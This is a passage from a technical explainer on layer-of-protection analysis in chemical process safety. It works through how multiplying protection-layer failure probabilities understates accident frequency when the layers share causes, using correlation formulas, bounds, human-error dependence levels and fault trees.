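# The error from multiplying protection-layer failure probabilities when layers share causes

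## What layer-of-protection analysis multiplies and why it needs independent layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified calculation that engineers in chemical plants and oil refineries use to estimate how often a particular accident will happen. The analyst takes one cause, called the initiating event, and one consequence, such as a pressure controller failing and a vessel bursting, and estimates how many times a year the initiating event will occur. Protection layers are devices, systems or human actions that can each stop the initiating event from becoming an accident. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by each layer's probability of failure, and compares the result with a frequency that the company has decided to tolerate.

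The multiplication gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Layers in the same plant often share something, such as a sensor or a maintenance crew, so a failure of one can make a failure of the next more likely. The accident can then happen many times more often than the company calculated.

Several chemical companies developed versions of layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) for internal use in the 1990s and published them in 1997. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), published the LOPA textbook in 2001. LOPA had already appeared in a late-1999 draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry. Bridges and Dowell, the textbook's principal authors, recount this history with Massello in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026). The three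 think engineers have probably carried out several million LOPAs. California requires its petroleum refineries to perform LOPA or a similar analysis, as Kazarians and Busby noted in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (2018).

### The steps of the calculation

LOPA starts from hazard scenarios that an earlier study has identified, usually one in which a team goes through the plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. Each scenario then needs a tolerable frequency, which depends on how bad the consequence is. In Kazarians and Busby's example, the company tolerates a first-aid injury at 0.1 per year and an accident with several deaths at 0.00001 per year.

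Next the analyst writes down the frequency of the initiating event. A typical figure for the failure of a control loop (the sensor, controller and valve that normally hold the pressure steady) is 0.1 per year, or once in ten years. All the other factors in the calculation must be probabilities. Bridges and colleagues have seen analysts mistakenly multiply two frequencies, which gives an answer in units of "per year squared".

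A demand is an occasion on which a protection layer has to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that it does not. The calculation gives credit only to independent protection layers (IPLs), whose performance does not depend on the initiating event or on any other credited layer. Independence is one of Kazarians and Busby's seven criteria for an IPL. The layer must also be able to stop the consequence by itself, achieve a known PFD, respond consistently, allow periodic testing, have protection against unauthorised changes, and fall under the plant's formal procedure for managing changes. A safeguard that fails any criterion gets no credit. In their experience, independence takes the most discussion, because someone may have to trace the wiring to find out whether two devices use the same transmitter or computer.

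Most safety devices sit idle nearly all the time, so their failures can go unnoticed. A relief valve that has corroded shut, for example, looks much like a working one. Plants therefore run periodic proof tests to find hidden failures and repair them. The probability that a device has already failed rises between tests, and the PFD in a LOPA worksheet is the average of that probability over the test interval, written PFDavg. For a single device that fails at a constant rate λ and is tested every T years, PFDavg is about λT/2. A device that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly has a PFDavg of about 0.01.

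These numbers come from Bridges and colleagues, who use them to show a limit of the method. If demands arrive more than twice as often as tests, the ordinary product no longer applies. With ten demands a year on the same device, the product would give 0.1 accidents a year, although the device fails only 0.02 times a year.

With the values in hand, the calculation is one line:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

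Some companies include further factors, such as the probability that a leak ignites or that someone is nearby. The scenario passes if the calculated frequency is no higher than the tolerable frequency. If it is higher, the company can use the gap between the two to work out how reliable an additional layer would have to be.

### A vessel that can burst

Take a vessel whose pressure control fails 0.1 times a year. An alarm calls an operator to act, and the two together fail on one demand in ten (PFD 0.1). If the pressure keeps rising, an automatic trip shuts off the feed (PFD 0.01). Last comes a spring-loaded relief valve that vents the vessel (PFD 0.01). The product is

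0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. Suppose the burst could kill several people, so that the tolerable frequency is 0.00001 per year. The vessel then passes with a factor of ten to spare. Taken by themselves, the trip and the relief valve make a two-layer case in which the product of the PFDs is 0.0001.

These are ordinary values, which analysts round up to a power of ten. The figures for the control loop, the operator and the relief valve all appear in Kazarians and Busby's tables, and they class a trip with a PFD of 0.01 as SIL 2, the second of four reliability grades for automatic safety functions. The relief valve's value has varied the most. Bridges and colleagues recall that the 2001 textbook's example table listed it as 0.001, and that a later CCPS committee concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more accurate. A correction to that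 table from AIChE also gives 0.01, along with a range from the literature of 0.1 to 0.00001.

The PFD of 0.01 assumes that nothing blocks the relief valve. Many relief valves have a block valve before or after them so that a crew can take the relief valve out for service, and crews sometimes leave the block valve shut. Studies at several companies found that the probability of this was 0.01 to 0.04, which is about the same as the relief valve's own PFD or higher. The committee therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with a block valve at 0.1 until the site could prove a lower value. The vessel in this example has no block valve.

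### Where independence enters

What decides whether the vessel bursts is the joint failure probability, the probability that all the layers fail on the same demand. Write A for "the trip fails" and B for "the relief valve fails". The chain rule of probability gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that the relief valve fails given that the trip has failed. This holds for any two events whatever. The LOPA worksheet has P(B) in the place of P(B | A), the relief valve's failure probability over all demands in place of its failure probability on those particular demands where the trip has already let the pressure through. Independence means that the two are equal. When they differ, the whole error of the product lies in that one substitution.

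A single number captures its size. The understatement factor is the joint failure probability divided by the product of the separate failure probabilities:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = P(B | A) / P(B).

The understatement factor equals 1 when the layers are independent. Suppose the trip and the relief valve each fail on one demand in a hundred overall, but the valve fails on one in ten of the demands where the trip has failed. The joint failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Multiplying the overall probabilities gives 0.0001, so the understatement factor is 10.

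A failed trip is evidence that maintenance may be poor or the fluid unusually sticky, and under those conditions the relief valve is also more likely to fail than it is on average. The trip does not have to damage the relief valve for this to be true. The order of the layers doesn't matter, because P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Some of the standard values are already high enough to include some failures from shared causes. Kazarians and Busby list a failure probability of 0.01 for a single relief valve and 0.001 for a pair, although squaring the single-valve figure would give 0.0001. They do not explain the figure for the pair, but later in the paper they ask analysts to count causes that could disable redundant devices together. Two valves of the same type on the same vessel are obvious candidates for such failures.

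The full scenario has a third layer and an initiating event, so the chain is longer. With I for the initiating event and C for "the operator does not stop the pressure rise after the alarm", the accident frequency is

frequency of I × P(C | I) × P(A | I and C) × P(B | I, C and A).

This line makes two separate assumptions about independence. The first is that each layer is independent of the initiating event. A layer's PFD comes from tests and records gathered in many circumstances, but the calculation needs its probability of failure on the demands that this initiating event creates. If the alarm and the control loop share a pressure transmitter that reads low, the loop lets the pressure rise and the alarm stays silent. The alarm's failure probability on these demands is close to 1. Even if the figures for the trip and the relief valve are correct, the vessel bursts 0.00001 times a year,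 not the 0.000001 in the worksheet.

Bridges and colleagues give an everyday example of the same mistake, with weather in place of a protection layer. An electric heater keeps a water pipe in Houston from freezing. The heater loses power once a year, and the temperature is below freezing for about a week a year, or 0.02 of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 frozen pipes a year, but freezing weather causes some of the power cuts. They therefore drop the weather factor and use 1 per year, which is fifty times higher. This is an upper limit, since the true figure would be that high only if every power cut happened in freezing weather.

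The layers must also be independent of each other. For example, a control valve may stick and the pressure rise when the process fluid has plugged both the small pipe to the trip's sensor and the inlet of the relief valve. Each layer might have a good PFD across the plant's history, and neither shares a cause with the control valve's failure, but they still fail together. With three layers, checking independence in pairs is not strictly enough, because the last term in the chain is the probability that the third layer fails given that the first two have both failed.

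### The rule, and how strictly to read it

Bridges and colleagues state without qualification that LOPA cannot be used if the layers are not independent. The analyst must instead use an event tree or a fault tree, diagrams that trace the combinations of failures leading to the accident and can therefore count a shared component once. They think analysts seldom break this rule on purpose, but one of them has seen organisations come close. The system was a trip with two sensors, one logic solver (the computer that decides whether to act) and two shut-off valves, and it needed only one working sensor and one working valve. This is one layer, but some organisations split it on paper into two independent trips, each with one sensor and one valve, and calculated a lower PFD. Their calculation left out the logic solver that both halves needed and any cause that could disable both sensors or both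 valves.

The independence rule also applies to people, so an analyst may count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once in a scenario. If the same shift answers two alarms, the analyst takes credit for only one. If a mistake by that shift is the initiating event, the analyst takes no credit for its response to the alarm.

IEC 61511 is less strict. Under its definition, a failure is dependent when its probability is not the product of the probabilities of the individual events, which is the chain-rule condition in words. Designers have to check, by judgement or calculation, that dependent failures between the layers, and between the layers and the control system, are unlikely enough compared with the protection the plant needs. The requirements part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), still includes a clause on preventing such failures. The guidance part, IEC's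 *Functional safety* (2016), covers LOPA in a non-binding annex, with a warning that such methods can underestimate risk when users neglect common causes or the independence of the layers. The set that IEC (2026) sells still contains both editions.

Shared causes must be very rare for the multiplication to be accurate. The product for the trip and the relief valve is 0.0001, so a shared cause that disables both on one demand in ten thousand doubles their joint failure probability, and few plants could rule out a cause that rare.

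Taken literally, the originators' rule would forbid LOPA almost everywhere, but they do not apply it quite that strictly. They let two control loops count as separate layers even though both plug into the same backplane, the board that connects the electronic cards. They also observe that the failure rates of all layers depend on the same management systems. They argue that below about 0.0001 accidents per year, errors by the people who operate and maintain everything outweigh the other risks, and the calculated figure is meaningless. The vessel's figure of 0.000001 is a hundred times below that threshold.

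Their evidence is the record of nuclear power. They report that licensing studies put the probability of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year, but that five to eight meltdowns have occurred in about 9,000 reactor-years, a rate of nearly one in a thousand. The comparison is crude because three of the eight meltdowns are missing from the public record, and because accident sequences that nobody thought of could explain the gap just as well as shared causes.

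### Full credit and no credit

LOPA credits a layer either fully or not at all, and both choices are wrong for an analyst who suspects partial dependence. This example keeps the earlier assumption that the relief valve fails on one in ten of the demands where the trip has failed, and treats the alarm as independent of both.

| Treatment of the relief valve | Trip and relief valve both fail | Vessel bursts, per year | Against the tolerable 0.00001 |
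|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit, PFD 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | Passes with a factor of 10 to spare |
| Actual dependence, 0.1 once the trip has failed | 0.001 | 0.00001 | Just passes |
| No credit | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Misses by a factor of 10 |

Giving the relief valve full credit hides that the plant has no margin left. If the valve failed on one in five of those demands, the vessel would miss its target while the worksheet still showed it passing comfortably. Refusing credit is the cautious choice, and the rule requires it within LOPA. But it ignores a valve that stops nine in ten of the pressure rises that reach it, so the company has to look for another layer with a PFD of 0.1.

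That extra layer has drawbacks besides its price. Bridges and colleagues complain that industry tends to overestimate risk and install automatic trips it does not need, though they attribute this to habits other than withholding credit. Every such trip will occasionally shut the plant down when nothing is wrong, and restarting a plant is one of the times when accidents happen.

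## How far the true joint probability can lie from the product

An analyst who wants to give the relief valve partial credit needs to know how strongly its failures coincide with the trip's. The usual measure is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that equals 0 when the two failures are independent. A short formula gives the exact error in the product from the correlation. Engineers at a plant almost never know the correlation, so they also use limits that hold for any correlation, and rules of thumb for picking a value between those limits.

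### The correlation formula

Let X be 1 on a demand where the trip fails and 0 on any other demand, and let Y record the relief valve's failures in the same way. The average of X over all demands is the trip's PFD, p₁, and the average of Y is the relief valve's PFD, p₂. XY is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of the two averages:

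covariance = joint failure probability − p₁p₂.

This is the amount by which LOPA's product is too low. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y gives the correlation, ρ. Because X is only ever 0 or 1, X² equals X, so the variance of X is p₁ − p₁² and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The same goes for Y. Rearranging gives

joint failure probability = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

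The trip and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01, so the square root is 0.0099. With a correlation of 0.05, the joint probability is 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0099, or about 0.0006, and the product understates it by a factor of about 6. With a correlation of 0.1, the joint probability is about 0.0011 and the factor is about 11.

The vessel just met its target with a partial dependence equivalent to a correlation of about 0.09, and it misses the target at a correlation of 0.1.

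A correlation of 0.09 would count as weak in most fields, but here it is enough to eliminate a tenfold safety margin. It is also far too small to measure at one plant. Over 10,000 demands, independent layers would fail together about once, and layers with a correlation of 0.05 would do so about six times. A vessel whose pressure control fails once in ten years would take 100,000 years to produce that many demands. Companies can pool test records from many sites, but the records must show the state of both devices on the same day, because separate failure rates don't show how often the devices fail together.

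The formula holds whatever makes the failures coincide, whether that is the kind of shared cause engineers describe with a beta factor or a demand that is unusually hard for both layers.

### Why the error grows as layers improve

When both layers have the same PFD, p, dividing the formula by p² gives

understatement factor = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p,

which is roughly 1 + ρ/p for reliable layers. The same correlation therefore matters more as p gets smaller.

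| PFD of each layer | Product | Joint failure probability at ρ = 0.05 | Joint failure probability at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0145 (factor 1.45) | 0.019 (factor 1.9) |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 (factor 6) | 0.0011 (factor 11) |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 (factor 51) | 0.0001 (factor 101) |

If p falls tenfold, the product falls a hundredfold, but the part of the joint failure probability that comes from correlation falls only about tenfold. A company that replaced both devices with ones ten times as reliable would record a hundredfold improvement in its worksheet, but at a correlation of 0.1, the real improvement would be a factor of about 11.

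The error could easily be larger than that, because the correlation can change. Suppose a shared cause disables both devices on one demand in 2,000. With PFDs of 0.01, this produces a correlation of about 0.05. If the new devices reduce only the faults that affect one device at a time, and both PFDs fall to 0.001, the correlation rises to about 0.5. The joint failure probability is still about 0.0005, but the product is only 0.000001. A correlation measured on old equipment is therefore an unreliable estimate of the correlation for new equipment.

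### Limits that need no knowledge of the dependence

Two layers cannot fail together more often than either one fails, so the joint failure probability is at most the smaller of the two PFDs. The lower limit comes from the demands on which at least one layer fails. Their share of all demands is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint failure probability, and no share can exceed 1. Together these give

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint failure probability ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

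Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. For the trip and the relief valve, they are 0 and 0.01. The product, 0.0001, is near the bottom of this range, so it can be too high by at most 0.0001 but too low by as much as 0.0099.

For two layers, the understatement factor can be at most the upper limit divided by the product, which equals one divided by the larger PFD, or 100 here. Adding the operator's response to the alarm (PFD 0.1) as a third layer lowers the product to 0.00001 but leaves the upper limit at 0.01, so the factor can reach 1,000. An analyst who knew nothing about the dependence could conclude only that the vessel bursts at most 0.001 times a year, which is a hundred times the tolerable frequency. This limit holds only if each PFD is correct for the demands that a control failure creates.

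Limits this wide rarely show whether the risk is tolerable when several people could die, but they can be enough when the consequences are minor. If the worst outcome were a first-aid injury, which the company in the earlier example tolerates up to 0.1 times a year, the scenario would meet that criterion even at the upper limit, and nobody would need to study the dependence between layers.

The upper limit also stops the correlation from reaching 1 when the PFDs differ. A correlation of 1 would require both layers to fail on exactly the same demands, and they would then have the same PFD. Take the operator's response (PFD 0.1) and the trip (PFD 0.01). Their failures overlap most when the operator fails on every demand where the trip fails. The joint failure probability is then 0.01, and the correlation is

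(0.01 − 0.001) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.30.

At this correlation the operator adds no protection beyond the trip, because every pressure rise that gets past the trip also gets past the operator. The value of 0.3 is best judged against the highest correlation possible for those two PFDs. Someone who reads it as moderate would badly underestimate the dependence between the layers.

### When the product overstates the risk

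Dependence can also be negative, so that a failure of one layer makes a failure of the other less likely. Suppose the trip fails only in freezing weather, when water in its sensor line turns to ice, and the relief valve fails only in summer, when heat makes the process liquid solidify and plug the inlet. The two never fail on the same day, so their joint failure probability is 0 and the product of 0.0001 is too high.

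Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, describe negative dependence between human actions, in which an error makes a later success more likely. For example, an operator who has just missed one alarm might watch more closely for the next one.

For two layers with PFDs of 0.01, the correlation cannot go below about −0.01, because the joint failure probability is zero at that point. Negative dependence would cancel some of the error from other causes, but an analyst needs a specific reason to expect it. Shared maintenance, weather and process fluid mostly create positive dependence.

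### The geometric-mean rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to choose single figures within such limits in the 1970s, when it calculated the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. An appendix to its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) covers "bounding techniques" for common-mode failures, an older name for failures of several components due to one cause.

Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, explain the study's rule with two valves that an operator mistakenly leaves closed after maintenance. The lower limit is the product of the two error probabilities, so the rule leaves out negative dependence. The upper limit is the smaller of the two. The study treated the unknown joint probability as lognormally distributed between these limits, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and took the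 median. That median is the geometric mean:

estimate = √(lower limit × upper limit).

For the trip and the relief valve, this is √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, ten times the product. The rule applied to failures that the study's analysts judged loosely coupled, and it required no data on joint failures.

Samanta and Mitra found the rule attractively simple but repeated an earlier review's complaint that the choice of the geometric mean is arbitrary. The lower limit is often unrealistically low, which lowers the estimate. They tried other distributions between the same limits. A normal distribution puts the estimate at the midpoint, which for the trip and the relief valve is about 0.005, five times the geometric mean.

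The study's estimate for control rods, which shut a reactor down, shows how much can depend on the choice between the geometric mean and the midpoint. The study put the probability that any one rod fails at 0.0001. If three neighbouring rods failed independently, the probability that all three fail would be one in a trillion, which is the lower limit. For the upper limit, the study assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean of these limits is one in a billion, while the midpoint is about one in two million, 500 times higher.

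The correlation formula makes the weakness easier to see. For two layers with the same PFD, the geometric-mean rule is equivalent to setting

ρ = √p / (1 + √p),

which is 0.24 for a PFD of 0.1, 0.09 for 0.01 and 0.03 for 0.001. Analysts who use the rule are therefore assuming, probably without intending to, that reliable layers are less correlated than unreliable ones. There is no general reason to expect this, and in the upgrade described earlier the opposite happened. Samanta and Mitra make the same criticism in other terms: the rule underestimates more and more as the separate failure probabilities fall.

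The answer also depends on how many layers the analyst combines in one application of the rule. If the rule covers only the trip and the relief valve, the calculated burst frequency is 0.00001 per year, which just meets the target. If it also includes the operator, the limits become 0.00001 and 0.01, their geometric mean is about 0.0003, and the calculated burst frequency is about three times the target.

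NRC had a reasonable defence for using a rough rule. It explained in the study's account of its failure data that a risk assessment could tolerate errors of about a factor of ten. Also, 51 of the 78 dominant accident sequences for one of the study's two reactors involved the failure of only one system or element, so there were no system failures to multiply. This defence is weaker for LOPA, because a factor of ten often decides whether a scenario passes and LOPA routinely multiplies the failure probabilities of layers.

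### Five levels of dependence between human actions

Samanta and Mitra also point out that human errors happen in sequence. Someone who miscalibrates the first of three instruments may repeat the mistake on the next two, but a mistake on the third cannot affect the first. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the NRC published as handbook NUREG/CR-1278 in 1983, accounts for this by calculating the probability of each error from what happened just before it.

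THERP begins with k, the probability that a person gets an action wrong when nothing earlier influences it. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely two actions are related in purpose, place and time. Each level has a formula for the probability of the second error given the first. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces these formulas, which are applied here to two operator responses that each have a PFD of 0.1.

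| Dependence | Second failure, given the first | Value for k = 0.1 | Both fail | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 1.45 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

LOPA's rule that an analyst may count a shift only once treats two responses by the same shift as completely dependent. Multiplying their failure probabilities assumes zero dependence, and THERP defines three levels of dependence between these extremes.

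Yang and Park show that all five formulas are versions of one:

probability of the second failure = a + (1 − a)k,

where the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When the two PFDs are equal, a is the same thing as the correlation ρ. "Low" dependence is therefore a correlation of 0.05. For two operator responses it raises the joint failure probability by less than half, but for two devices with PFDs of 0.01 it would raise it about sixfold. The weight also sets a floor. Under low dependence, the second action fails at least one time in twenty after the first has failed, however reliable it is on its own.

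LOPA values need care in these formulas when the PFDs differ. Suppose the first action has a PFD of 0.1 and the second 0.01. High dependence gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.505, or about 0.05, which is five times the upper limit of 0.01. The contradiction arises because a LOPA PFD is an average over all demands, including those where an earlier error has made a second error likely, whereas k excludes that influence. An analyst who has only the LOPA figure should at least check that the result does not exceed the smaller PFD.

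According to Yang and Park, the weights had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Herberger and Boring object that the levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently; for instance, no level lies between 1/7 and 1/2.

Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from experiments. Student operators on a nuclear plant simulator raised a reactor from 2% to 50% power, and the researchers recorded which steps each student got wrong. For one pair of steps, students failed the earlier step in a quarter of the attempts and both steps in 2 of 15, so they failed the later step in about 53% of the cases where they had failed the earlier one. With k set at 0.001, a standard value from another method, the weight is also 53%. The eight pairs they list have weights from 20% to 100%,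 all above THERP's moderate level.

This is a reason to distrust the low and moderate levels, but weak evidence for any particular replacement. Each weight comes from one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 attempts. Every pair on the list failed together at least once, and a pair that never did would have had a weight of zero. The weight also depends on k. The later step in the example failed in a third of all attempts, and setting k to that rate instead of 0.001 lowers the weight from 53% to 30%. Yang and Park chose the small value because the observed failure rates may already include the influence of earlier errors. But students may also fail often because the task is hard for them, and Yang and Park chose students because professionals rarely made mistakes on this simulator. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

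### Event trees with conditional probabilities

A more direct approach is to estimate P(B | A) and use it in the calculation. An event tree makes this easy to lay out. It starts from the initiating event and splits at each layer into success and failure branches, and the analyst can give a layer a different failure probability on each path that leads to it.

For example, an alarm might stay silent on one demand in ten, and the operator might miss the pressure rise one time in twenty when the alarm sounds and nine times in ten when it does not. Over all demands, the operator misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135 of the pressure rises. The alarm and operator both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Multiplying the alarm's failure probability by the operator's average gives 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.0135, so the true joint probability is almost seven times the product.

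Mott, Kivistik and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing conditional probabilities and statistical independence in layers of protection analysis*, calculated the probability of disaster with conditional probabilities and with the independence assumption in three cases. The simplest had an alarm and an operator. The other two had a chemical reactor and an operator, with more layers in each successive case. In most scenarios, assuming independence gave a lower probability of disaster, and they warn that a company could end up with fewer layers than it needs. Mott (2020), in the thesis behind the paper, *Conditional Dependence of Individual Events and Outcome Probabilities in Chemical Processes*, concluded that accurate figures require conditional probabilities however many independent layers a plant has.

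For its two reactor cases, *Quantifying the Conditional Dependencies between Layers of Protections in Event Tree Analysis* (2021) uses a Monte Carlo simulation that draws the probability of each event at random. This guards against a result that depends on one convenient set of inputs, but the comparison can't show how large the error is in a working plant, where the conditional probabilities depend on the equipment and the people. The direction of the error also depends on the conditional probabilities used.

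## Fault trees and event trees for components that layers share

An event tree requires the probability that the second layer fails given that the first has failed, which analysts usually have to estimate by judgment. If the two layers depend on each other only because they share a component, analysts can calculate this probability with a fault tree, which breaks each layer's failure down into failures of its parts.

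### Gates, basic events and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top, such as "nothing stops the pressure rise", and failures of single components, called basic events, at the bottom. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs does. Engineers first used the method in 1961, on a missile launch control system (Jahanian, 2025, *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*).

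In an automatic trip, a transmitter measures the pressure, a logic solver determines whether to trip, and a valve closes. The trip fails if any of these parts fails, so they go under an OR gate. Two trips that can each prevent the accident go under an AND gate, because both must fail for the accident to happen. If the inputs are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and can add them at an OR gate as long as they are small. A LOPA worksheet amounts to one AND gate with a PFD at each input. Kenexis, a safety consulting firm, notes that LOPA can analyse only logical ANDs.

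Solving a fault tree means finding its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the accident. Jahanian's example is a trip with two separate ways of detecting the hazard and two shut-off valves, either of which is sufficient. It has seven minimal cut sets, all pairs, and a total failure probability of 0.000045. Failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of that, so better sensors would barely reduce it.

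### One transmitter under two trips

In this example, a second automatic trip that opens a vent replaces the vessel's spring-operated relief valve, which has no transmitter to share. Both trips have a PFD of 0.01 and read the same pressure transmitter, which accounts for 0.002 of each PFD. The remaining 0.008 comes from parts the trips do not share.

Write S for "the shared transmitter has failed", A for a failure in the first trip's own parts and B for a failure in the second's. Neither trip acts if

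(S or A) and (S or B).

MOCUS, a standard algorithm that Jahanian describes, works from the top of the tree down. It replaces each gate with its inputs and starts a new row for every input of an OR gate. Here it gives four combinations: S with S, S with B, A with S, and A with B. The first is simply S, because there is only one transmitter. The next two are redundant, because S alone already disables both trips. What remains is

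S or (A and B).

The transmitter has become a minimal cut set by itself. The joint failure probability is about

0.002 + 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.00206,

and the product of the two PFDs is 0.0001, so the understatement factor is about 21. (Adding the two terms counts the overlap between them twice, but here that changes the answer by less than one part in 10,000.)

Multiplying out the product makes the mistake visible:

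0.01 × 0.01 = (0.002 × 0.002) + (0.002 × 0.008) + (0.008 × 0.002) + (0.008 × 0.008).

The first term should be 0.002, but multiplying the layers' failure probabilities makes it 0.000004, the probability that two separate transmitters both fail. The product would be correct if each trip had its own transmitter.

If the control loop and the alarm use their own transmitters, the vessel bursts about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00206 = 0.00002 times a year. That is twice the tolerable frequency, but the LOPA worksheet still shows a tenfold margin.

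A fault tree does not by itself prevent the error. An analyst who calculates the tree one gate at a time, from the bottom up, gets 0.01 from each OR gate, multiplies at the AND gate and arrives at 0.0001 again. This shortcut is safe only if no basic event feeds more than one gate. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes a fault tree with a shared event as a directed acyclic graph, in which one event can have several parents, so it isn't a tree in the mathematical sense.

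### How small the shared part has to be

The table keeps both PFDs at 0.01 and varies the part that comes from the transmitter.

| Shared part of each PFD | Share of each trip's failures | Joint failure probability | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50% | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 20% | 0.00206 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.00108 | 11 |
| 0.0005 | 5% | 0.00059 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.00020 | 2 |
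| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 0.00011 | 1.1 |

For a shared part s and layers with equal PFDs p, the understatement factor is roughly 1 + s/p². The error therefore depends on the size of s relative to p², but an engineer looking at one trip's failure records would naturally compare s with p. If p is 0.01, a component that causes 1% of a trip's failures looks negligible in those records but doubles the joint failure probability. The component's share of a trip's failures is also close to the correlation between the two trips, so if a fifth of each PFD is shared, the correlation is about 0.2.

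As with the upgrade described earlier, making everything except the transmitter more reliable hardly helps, and adding a third trip that uses the same transmitter would help almost as little.

*Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) shows how a shared component limits the risk reduction that a design can achieve. In its example, two fire and gas layers use one logic solver. The first layer isolates a gas leak, and the second releases the pressure and starts the firewater. Each layer's PFD is the sum of the PFDs of its own part and the shared part, and a logic solver with a PFD of 0.0001 limits the two layers together to a 10,000-fold reduction in risk. By the same reasoning, the transmitter in the vessel example limits any number of trips to a 500-fold reduction.

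### Joining the fault trees to an event tree

A fault tree for each layer can supply the probabilities on an event tree's branches. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) describes this combination as the standard approach in most engineering sectors. But if the analyst solves each fault tree separately and copies the results onto the branches, both trips will have a failure probability of 0.01 on every branch, and the event tree will reproduce the LOPA product, including its error.

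To calculate the probability of the path on which both trips fail, the analyst joins the two fault trees under an AND gate and reduces them together. Dividing the result, 0.00206, by the first trip's PFD of 0.01 gives the probability that the second trip fails when the first has failed, about 0.21. When the first trip has worked, the probability that the second fails is only about 0.008, because the transmitter must be sound for the first to work.

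An analyst can also branch the event tree on whether the transmitter works, before the branches for either trip. In the fraction 0.002 of demands where the transmitter has failed, both trips are certain to fail. In the other 0.998, the trips are independent, and both fail with probability 0.008 × 0.008. The total is again 0.00206. Tolo and Andrews call this branching step instantiation, which means fixing the state of whatever two events both depend on so that they become independent of each other. This is easy to follow with one shared component, but ten would require 1,024 combinations of working and failed components. Reducing the cut sets avoids listing them all.

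*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* (Jin and Summers, 2016) applies a coupled calculation of this kind to a long-distance gas pipeline. Jin and Summers call layers "pseudo-independent" when they share no component but are still subject to common-cause failure.

### When the control loop shares the component

Sharing between a layer and the initiating event is more dangerous than sharing between two layers, because a single failure can both create the demand and disable the protection. *Field Device Sharing Between Control and Safety Systems* (Boudreaux, 2011) relays a case from Ed Marszal of Kenexis. One flow transmitter on a refinery heater served both the flow controller and the low-flow trip. The insulation fell off in cold weather, the small pipes to the transmitter froze, and the reading stuck. When an operator lowered the flow setting,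 the stuck reading was above the new setting, so the controller kept closing the valve until flow stopped. The trip used the same reading, so it did not activate, and the heater exploded.

The liquid nitrogen release that killed six people at a Georgia poultry plant in January 2021 had a similar cause. The tube that measured and controlled the nitrogen level in a freezer was bent, according to the CSB (2026), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that the agency called the tube a "single point of failure".

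Dowell (2021), in *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*, takes 0.0167 failures a year as a typical figure for one sensor. Suppose a control loop fails 0.1 times a year, including those sensor failures, and the trip has a PFD of 0.01. LOPA would multiply 0.1 by 0.01 and get 0.001 accidents a year. If the trip reads the same sensor, every sensor failure causes an accident, as do 1% of the other 0.0833 loop failures. The total is about 0.0175 accidents a year, nearly 18 times the LOPA figure, although this assumes that every sensor failure is of the dangerous kind.

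IEC 61511 therefore forbids using a safety device for control if its failure would also create the demand, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Because the trip gives no protection against these failures, Kenexis' *Sharing BPCS SIS field equipment* requires the company to show that dangerous failures of the device, and strictly of the whole loop around it, occur less often than the accident's tolerable frequency. A sensor failure rate of 0.0167 per year is more than 1,000 times the vessel's target of 0.00001 per year.

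Sharing a component with the control loop does no such harm if a control failure can't cause the accident. Kenexis gives the example of shared flow transmitters in a trip against backflow. Only a failure of the feed pump could cause the backflow, so a faulty transmitter would not create a demand on the trip.

### One trip counted as two

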